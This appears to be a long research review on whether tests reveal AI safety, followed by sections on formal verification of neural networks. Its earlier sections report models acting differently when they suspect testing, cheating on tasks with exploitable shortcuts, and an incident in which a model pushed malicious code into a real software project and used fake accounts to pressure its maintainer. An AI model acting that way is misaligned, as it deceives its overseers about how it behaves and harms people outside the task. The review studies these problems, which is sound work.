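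But the switch depended on the exact wording. Santos-Grueiro rewrote the introductions without changing their meaning and ran 2,880 more trials, half about evaluation and half about deployment. The model gave the correct label in 458 of the evaluation trials and one of the deployment trials. It produced neither label in two thirds of all trials.

So the model had learned to respond to particular words, not to testing in general, and a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd. The experiment shows that a language model can switch its behaviour in response to a sign of testing. It doesn't show that a model would learn to do this without being trained to, and the two behaviours were only labels, not safe and harmful answers.

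### Why more of the same tests do not help

One might object that finite data never single out one hypothesis. A thousand coin tosses are compatible with many slightly different biases, but we can still estimate the bias, and more tosses reduce the error.

With a model that responds to signs of testing, part of the error stays the same. Let p_test be its failure rate in tests and p_use its failure rate in real use. The testers' error is then

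estimate − p_use = (estimate − p_test) + (p_test − p_use).

More tests bring the estimate closer to p_test, but they don't reduce the difference between p_test and p_use, so they can make testers more confident in a wrong estimate of p_use. Suppose a model never fails in tests but fails on 5 per cent of real requests. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent after 1,000 clean tests and 0.0003 per cent after a million, but the failure rate in use is still 5 per cent.

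Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Visible guardrails mark the safe path in every test, but only half the time in deployment. One version of the agent always tries to avoid the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut if it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs, the safe version failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the failure rates were 0.024 per cent for the safe version and 48.4 per cent for the other.

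A dozen test layouts without guardrails would almost certainly have exposed the bad agent. Testers could expose a bad language model in the same way if they knew which signs it responded to, but those signs may be subtle or may occur only in combination.

### From planted triggers to evaluation awareness

In the earliest well-known examples of this problem, researchers deliberately trained models to behave conditionally. Hubinger and colleagues, for instance, trained code-writing models to respond to a trigger year. Later work, including the backdoors Clarke and colleagues created, made such training harder to detect. But critics could still say these models behaved conditionally only because someone had trained them to.

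Since then, models have begun to recognise tests without anyone deliberately giving them the ability. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, trace the first reports to Claude 3 Opus in 2024, which remarked during a task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to check whether it was paying attention. The share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering the activations linked to this awareness.

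Li and colleagues directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked twelve models which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest scored highest.

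These scores measure how well models can tell, when asked, that they are being tested, but not how often they consider this unprompted or whether it changes their behavior.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, without being prompted, that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This figure comes from one test, and a model that considers a possibility may not believe it or act on it. We would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it does so just as often, its behaviour in tests may still be a good guide to its behaviour in use.

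*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often another model, Beam, says it is being tested during safety evaluations and on real traffic. The two rates were similar except on a jailbreak test. The report adds that a model may notice a test without saying so, so silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

Researchers can check whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without a sign of testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The task offered an easy way to cheat, and the model took it in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose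 rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

This is the most direct evidence here that a sign of testing can change a current model's behaviour, though peralice calls the work tentative. It used one added line, which the model might have read as a hint about how to behave. Another result also suggests this. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than Opus 5.5 on tests built to tempt it, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark.

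When Anthropic looked for such effects inside its models, an assessor using interpretability tools judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36 per cent of Opus 5.5's. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems fair, because readers cannot work out from a count of affected transcripts how far to adjust the safety results.

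### Replaying an incident

A model that suspects a test may also behave worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Its reasoning described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

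AISI (2026) therefore investigated whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point in the transcript where the model was about to submit the code. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, inserting up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet.

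Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they asked it separately, it took about four edits on average before it said, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

These results make it hard to explain the attack as an honest mistake about who was real. They don't show how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use. Each run started with a model that had already planned the attack, and the replay was itself a simulation, which the model might have suspected.

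Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
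| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The high rates prove existence claims about behaviour in these scenarios, but the low ones are harder to interpret. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. Newer Anthropic models attacked less but mentioned a possible test much more often, so the cause may be better training or recognition of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

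GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero has a different weakness, because the model's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles when it stopped short of an attack. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32 per cent could overstate how often it would attack in real use, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. Even so, the attacks broke the rules of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, and Mythos 5 had described a real person as simulated.

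### Making tests harder to recognise

Behavioural tests become more informative as the signs of testing become weaker. Suppose the only difference between tests and real use is a sign that appears in 60 per cent of tests and 40 per cent of real requests. A model that always fails without the sign and never fails with it would fail in 40 per cent of tests and 60 per cent of real requests. That gap of 20 percentage points is the largest that any response to the sign could produce.

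Santos-Grueiro gives a general version of this limit. The probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most

√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between everything the model sees and whether it is in a test. It measures how much the model could learn about its situation from what it sees. If tests and use look exactly alike, I is zero and the failure rates must be equal. In the example, I is about 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, which gives the same limit of 20 points.

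Testers can reduce I by, for example, drawing test prompts from real conversations or using copies of real code projects. This could make tests a good guide to common failures, but it helps much less with claims about very rare ones. If the sign appeared in 50.5 per cent of tests and 49.5 per cent of real requests, the failure rates could still differ by one percentage point, a difference of 10,000 failures per million uses.

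Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's challenge was realistic partly because the model had internet access, which also let it reach a real maintainer. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default, and the simulations that replace real services may be easier for models to recognise as tests.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real use for a test. In the four earlier incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread the evidence that its surroundings were real. A model that makes this mistake may behave in the real world as it does in tests, including when its test behaviour is bad.

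Monitoring a model in use avoids the need to make tests realistic, because the requests are real, and it can find things that tests missed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider use inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had found it hard to test long tasks involving networks in a short time.

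A model may still notice that it is being monitored, and AISI warns that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitoring also detects a failure only after it happens. Developers can limit the damage by releasing a model to a few users first and reviewing its actions before giving more people access. But for irreversible failures, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, they need evidence of safety before anyone uses the model.

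## Formal verification of neural networks

A mathematical proof could provide evidence of safety before anyone uses a system, and that evidence would not depend on which inputs testers chose or whether the model recognised a test. A network's weights completely describe its calculation, and programs called verifiers can search for proofs about it. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a rule for the outputs. The verifier tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output that obeys the rule, or to find a counterexample, an input whose output breaks it.

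### Passing a region through the layers

Suppose a tiny network controls an air conditioner that can both cool and heat. Its input x is the number of degrees by which the room is above its target temperature, and can be anything from −4 to 4. One node multiplies x by 0.5, the other multiplies it by −0.5, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The first node sets the cooling power in kilowatts and the second sets the heating power, so the total power is

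y = max(0, 0.5x) + max(0, −0.5x).

The claim is that y never exceeds 3.

The input x can take infinitely many values, so the verifier passes the whole range through the network instead of trying them one by one. If x is between −4 and 4, then 0.5x is between −2 and 2, and the first node outputs something between 0 and 2. The same is true of the second node, so the total is between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. A total of 4 would require full cooling and full heating at once, which cannot happen. The bounds allow it because the verifier calculates each node's range separately, ignoring that the two nodes share an input.

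The operation max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is on when it passes z through and off when it outputs zero. The verifier can consider the two cases for the first node separately:

- If the node is on, x is between 0 and 4. The first node outputs at most 2 and the second outputs 0, so the total is at most 2.
- If the node is off, x is between −4 and 0. The first node outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2, so the total is again at most 2.

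Every x belongs to one of these cases, so the claim is true. If the limit had been 1.8 kilowatts, the bound of 2 in each case would have exceeded it, and the verifier would have searched for a counterexample. It would have found one at x = 4, where the power is 2 kilowatts. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting cases until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

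Splitting every node would take far too long, because 300 nodes have more than 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. But many nodes stay on or stay off throughout a region and don't need to be split. For example, if x were between 1 and 4, the first node would always be on.

Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) lies on or below the line 0.5z + 1. The first node's output is therefore at most 0.25x + 1, and the second's is at most −0.25x + 1. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, giving an upper bound of 2 without splitting. The lines work better than the simple ranges because they include each node's dependence on x.

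### From ACAS Xu to image recognition

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. There are 45 of these networks, each with five inputs and 300 nodes. Apart from its ReLUs, such a network is a set of linear equations, which computers can solve quickly. Reluplex first finds values that fit the equations, even if some ReLUs have the wrong output, and then repairs those ReLUs. It treats a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to, and according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), in many cases it never does. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, but some of the ACAS Xu proofs took days and others never finished.

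Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The verifiers proved 139 of the claims and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network's layers on a GPU and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. The table gives its results on five sets of problems.

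| Type of network | Parameters per network | What each claim covers | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | every state of the system | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | a region around one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
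| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, mostly weights. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, but its verification problems were easier, partly because some allowed only one pixel to change. The transformer problems were also harder because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the easiest ones. Language models are transformers too, usually with billions of parameters.

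### One neighbourhood or the whole domain

Most of the competition's image problems are local claims, meaning claims about the neighbourhood of one input. Take a small colour photograph of a ship, stored as 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. If x₀ is the photograph, a typical local claim is

for every image x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ 1 for all i, then label(x) = "ship".

The claim is that the network still recognises the ship if each number in the image changes by at most one. About 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images meet this condition, far too many to run through the network, yet a verifier can sometimes prove the claim in under 100 seconds. The proof does not cover a photograph of the same ship from another angle, because most of its numbers would differ by much more than one.

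Researchers often repeat the proof for thousands of test images. One network in the competition labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66 per cent of all the test images, a verifier can prove that no change of up to two steps per number would alter the correct label. The 66 per cent figure describes the neighbourhoods of a sample of images, so applying it to new photographs requires the usual assumptions about sampling. Training a network to withstand larger changes tends to reduce its accuracy. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight steps, labels only 57 per cent of images correctly, and 35 per cent of all images have a proof.

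A global claim covers the whole domain. The safety certificates in the table are networks that mark which states of a machine are safe. The verifier has to prove that every state marked safe meets the safety limits, and that the controller never moves the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. The second condition makes "the state is marked safe" an invariant, like "the value is even" for the counter, so the proof covers runs of any length. α,β-CROWN proved the claim for six of the 12 networks and refuted it for the other six. The state of each machine is described by only two to six numbers.

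A global claim about photographs is harder to write down, because nobody can define "every picture of a ship" as a set of pixel values. A local claim avoids this problem because it is defined around a picture that a person has already labelled.

### What a proof leaves out

Language raises the same specification problem. For instance, the sentence classifiers in the competition have to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers shorten to 30. They convert a set of rewordings in the same way and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The claim is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

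α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662, but neither result translates directly into English. A proof does not cover a new rewording that falls outside the box, and a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

A proof about a machine also relies on a mathematical description of its surroundings. In another set of 80 problems, the claim is that a controller keeps a drone stable. The researchers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, because verifiers handle ReLUs more easily. Two verifiers settled all 80 problems. Their proofs apply to the network, so relying on them for a real drone requires evidence that it flies as the network predicts, including in wind or with a worn motor.

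Even the network in the proof may differ slightly from the one that runs. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Suppose someone adds this term to the air conditioner's power:

(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 − x.

In exact arithmetic the term is always zero, so the proof that the power never exceeds 3 kilowatts still holds. But near 100 million, ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. When x is −4, the computer rounds the first sum to 100,000,000, so the term comes to 4 and the air conditioner draws 6 kilowatts.

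Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that people can exploit floating-point errors systematically. They found inputs for which a verifier's supposedly proven claims about an existing network were false, and built networks that made another verifier give wrong answers. This gap is easier to close than the others because floating-point arithmetic follows exact rules. A verifier can include rounding in its bounds, and at least one in the competition does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

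Verifiers also have bugs. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for the overall winner. But the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers to other problems as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They accept a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a counterexample, so ACT's full score on the transformers is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

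### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend this approach from small controllers to the most capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose doing this with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide such guarantees.

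*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that harm by a superintelligent adversary has to be impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break, because trying to prevent it is not enough.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one of several methods but objects to the larger claims made for it. The first objection is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers. The competition results support this, since the largest network verified there had 138 million parameters and the claims about it were local. The second objection is that a proof based on a world model still requires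 someone to show that the model matches reality. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, and Hatfield-Dodds replies that biology is nowhere near able to support such a proof.

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that if it were remotely practical to prove that a drone cannot crash, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox, we should be able to name several such proofs, because they would be worth a lot of money even without advanced AI. He also doubts that anyone can write complete rules for the physical world or measure its starting state accurately enough for such proofs.

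In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro accepted most of its specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, which would make proofs more necessary. He also expects AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to find. Better mathematical AI partly answers the argument from economics, since proofs may be missing because they were too expensive, but it doesn't help where the missing part is knowledge of biology or the weather.

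The objection that the world model only moves the problem seems right, but moving it can be useful because people can read, dispute and test an assumption such as "the other aircraft flies straight." Software can also check the assumption during a flight and switch to a backup controller if the assumption fails. Ammann plans for this kind of monitoring in *Safeguarded AI*. It works when the software can detect a wrong assumption in time, but if a world model wrongly classes a DNA sequence as harmless, the first sign of the mistake may be an outbreak.

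Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has tried to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original goal, a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, for example when balancing an electricity grid. In late 2025, ARIA narrowed the programme's aims because general AI models were improving faster than it had expected. It moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

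By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will end in 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. This field is less open to the critics' objections, because a program's code is already an exact description of what it should do, and the program interacts mostly with other code and hardware. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by red teams in tests that included a crewed helicopter.

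### What AI-written proofs change

AI has improved at mathematics about as quickly as Omohundro hoped. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November. This conjecture from the 1970s states that no method using only additions and multiplications can efficiently calculate the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, for large grids. The proofs rule out infinitely many methods, most of which nobody has written down. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis days earlier in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

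AI can now do much of the labour of formal verification. Proofs about software used to take so much expert work that few people attempted them for large programs. AI can now write long proofs, which a small, trusted program checks. It can also write verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck was the runner-up in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, with no penalties. The difficulty of accounting for floating-point rounding errors is also mostly labour, so AI should help there too.

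Better proof search does not help people state the right claim. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on VP ≠ VNP, notes that Lean checks every step but cannot determine whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. Mathematicians can check this for VP ≠ VNP because they agree on the definitions and can compare them with the formal version, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless answer. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. One of those assumptions is the world model, whose accuracy has to be tested with measurements and experiments.

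A claim must also be true before anyone can prove it. More than a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled ended in a counterexample, and a known jailbreak is already a counterexample to the claim that a chatbot can't be jailbroken. When a claim is false, a better prover can only find the failure sooner, and developers have to change the system or make a weaker claim.

Some true claims about neural networks may have no proof short enough to write down. One set of competition problems turns Boolean formulas into small ReLU networks, so that a network breaks its rule for some input exactly when its formula has a solution. A verifier that quickly settled every such network would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Most also believe that no method of proof gives short proofs for all the formulas that have no solution. If they are right, some networks built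 this way would follow their rule for every input but have no proof of this short enough to check.

Networks trained for a purpose may be more orderly than these worst cases. The proof about the even counter was short because it used a fact about how the counter worked, and a short proof about a large network would probably need a similar fact about its weights.

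## Proofs that replace cases with knowledge of the mechanism

Gross and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a network's mechanism can shorten a proof about it. They could run the small network described earlier on all 16,777,216 possible inputs, so they could compare every proof with the true answer.

The network takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences, or less than 2.5 per cent of all possible sequences. When run on every possible sequence, the networks had an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The researchers then devised 102 proof strategies. Each combines a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical proof that the bound is correct for any weights.

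### How the networks find the largest number

These networks are among the simplest transformers, with a single layer that contains only attention. Attention gives each input token a weight and mixes information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. Here the tokens are the four numbers, and the network gives its answer at the last one.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights of one network and found that it gives larger numbers more attention. Each increase of one multiplies a number's attention weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 41, 40, 7, the 41 gets about 77 per cent of the attention, the 40 gets nearly all the rest, and the other two get almost none. Each number then raises the score of the matching answer in proportion to its attention weight, so 41 gets the highest score.

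The other 150 networks work the same way. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed its effect on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this can make the answer wrong only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

### From 16.8 million cases to fewer than 200,000

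Take the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30 and any wrong answer, say 47. Each number in the sequence pushes the score of 47 up or down relative to the score of 50. Let f(10) be the push from a 10, multiplied by the attention it attracts, and so on. If we ignore the small effect of order, the network prefers 50 to 47 exactly when

f(10) + f(20) + f(50) + f(30) < 0.

Now suppose it gives the right answer for two simpler sequences, 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. Then

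2f(10) + f(50) + f(30) < 0 and 2f(20) + f(50) + f(30) < 0.

Adding these and halving the result gives the first inequality, so the network must also rank 50 above 47 on the original sequence. The same argument applies to every other wrong answer.

The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the worst order for each set of numbers, which leaves fewer than 200,000 combinations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

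As with the sorting networks, the argument depends on the network's design. A single layer of attention cannot represent a rule such as "if both 10 and 20 appear, answer 0". A network with more layers could contain that rule, and it would then pass both simpler tests but fail the original sequence.

The saving in computation grows with the length of the sequence. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

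### What a shorter proof gives up

The sub-cubic proof cannot try every possible third number, so it groups together all the numbers well below the largest. It takes the most attention any of them could receive and the most any of them could push the output toward a wrong answer, and checks that the network would still answer correctly if one number did both. There may be no such number, so the test can be stricter than any real input requires. If another number is too close to the largest for this to work, the proof counts the sequence as a failure.

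The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified further | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and loses less than five percentage points. Cutting the operations by another factor of 16 loses another 25 points. The last two proofs save little or no computation on a network this small, but the computation they need would grow more slowly with network size.

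Bounding two parts of a network separately ignores whatever they have in common, as with the air conditioner that seemed to heat and cool at full power at the same time. To guarantee 70.2 per cent, Gross and colleagues first split off the part of one quantity that varies most and added it to the other. Without that step, the proof guarantees only 34.9 per cent.

The proof guarantees that the network is correct on 95.3 per cent of sequences and leaves open whether it fails on any of the other 4.7 per cent. If only average accuracy mattered, testing 10,000 random sequences would give a much closer estimate. The proof is more useful to someone who expects an attacker to choose the inputs, because it holds for every sequence it covers, although the attacker can still choose from the 4.7 per cent it does not cover.

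### Unexplained dimensions

Gross and colleagues also measured how much of each network a proof leaves unexplained. They counted the values that have to be calculated in the proof because the explanation doesn't predict them, and called the total the proof's unexplained dimensions.

Running every sequence treats the network as a black box that produces 64 scores, one for each possible answer, for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof needs three 64 × 64 tables, which cover attention, copying and a direct route from the last number to the answer, and two small tables for the effects of position. Together the tables hold 12,800 numbers, or roughly 2¹⁴, which determine the scores for every sequence.

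A proof can skip a calculation only if some known fact limits the result, so shorter proofs require more understanding. The attention table has 4,096 entries, but one pattern accounts for nearly all of it. Larger numbers score higher, whatever the last number is. In a standard decomposition of the table, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can use the pattern in place of the full table and add an allowance for the remainder.

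This approach did not work for the copying table. Gross and colleagues know that the table copies, but not how the smaller tables inside it combine to do so. Each of their proofs therefore has to calculate all 4,096 entries.

Overall, proofs that used more understanding of the mechanism did not give better guarantees, because those that used the most also simplified the network the most. Among proofs of the same kind, though, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention fitted the single pattern more closely. For the kind of proof where this trend was clearest, the fit accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

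### How small errors grow

The remainder of the attention table shows why the guarantees fall so quickly. After Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from the table in the network they studied most closely, the leftover entries within any row differed by at most 1.85. Moving from one number to the next changes the attention score by about 7 on the same scale, so the leftovers hardly affect which number gets the most attention.

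But finding the 1.85 means multiplying four smaller tables together, which the shorter proof is meant to avoid. Without that multiplication, the researchers could only bound the leftovers in each table and assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Three methods of doing this gave limits of 43, 97 and 2,732.

With an allowance of 97, a proof cannot rule out that the network attends more to a number 13 below the largest than to the largest. The largest number leads by 14 or more in fewer than 40 per cent of random sequences. Multiplying some of the tables first reduces the allowance to 5.7. The last two rows of the table above differ in whether this is done, and the guarantee falls from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent without it.

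The actual leftover errors look like random noise, which mostly cancels. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum will usually be within 20 of zero, but it could be 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can explain why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks no short explanation exists.

Extra layers make this worse. Suppose each layer can triple any error it receives and adds a new error of 1. The worst-case error is then 1 after the first layer, 4 after the second, 13 after the third and more than 265,000 after the twelfth.

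### Other tasks and a larger network

Later studies tried the method on harder mechanisms. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

Wu and colleagues use their explanation of a network to build an idealized version that follows the explanation exactly. The idealized version treats all pairs alike, so a single run is enough to find the margin by which the right answer outscores every wrong one. They then calculate how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this possible difference, the real network must also be right.

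This proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but the average guarantee across all 100 was 50.4 per cent, because it guaranteed nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not work as the explanation described. Some lacked part of the expected structure. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of zero for all 100.

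*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Besides attention, the networks have a layer of 512 ReLU nodes, which earlier researchers had explained only by running every input through it. Yip and colleagues found that each node acts like one of the thin rectangles students use to estimate the area under a curve, and that the sum of the nodes approximates the area the network needs.

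They used this to calculate limits on the layer's error without running every input. In the network they studied most closely, the limits were between 48 and 70 per cent of the size of the correct result, while the true errors were between 3 and 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues attributed the difference to an incomplete understanding of the rectangles, which overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. They could not find a quick way to calculate how far the overlaps and gaps cancel out.

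Both studies extended the method to new mechanisms, and Wu and colleagues got close to the true accuracy for nearly half their networks, but neither study removed the trade-off. Their tasks also had exact right answers and few enough inputs to test every one, and people had to work out each explanation by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate that work. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe the activations in many layers of another network as combinations of a few features, such as "the name of a character". The paper gives a general procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof, and applies it to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The procedure gives a useful bound for some single layers, but for the whole model the error terms are so large that the proof guarantees nothing.

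Much of the error arises where several features affect the same node, because the proof treats the strongest feature as if it acted alone. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30 per cent of the total input to a node. Penalising overlaps during training raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. Raising it to 80 per cent made the description about 20 per cent less accurate. This is progress on one source of error, but attention and other parts of the model need similar treatment.

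### Can such proofs scale?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including the many that are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Ruling these out means proving that the network lacks some structure, and such proofs are notoriously hard. ARC's example is the digits of π, which look random, although mathematicians had not proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time.

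Better AI provers weaken the objection that these proofs are difficult, but they cannot help if no explanation of why a large network's errors cancel is simpler than the full list of its weights.

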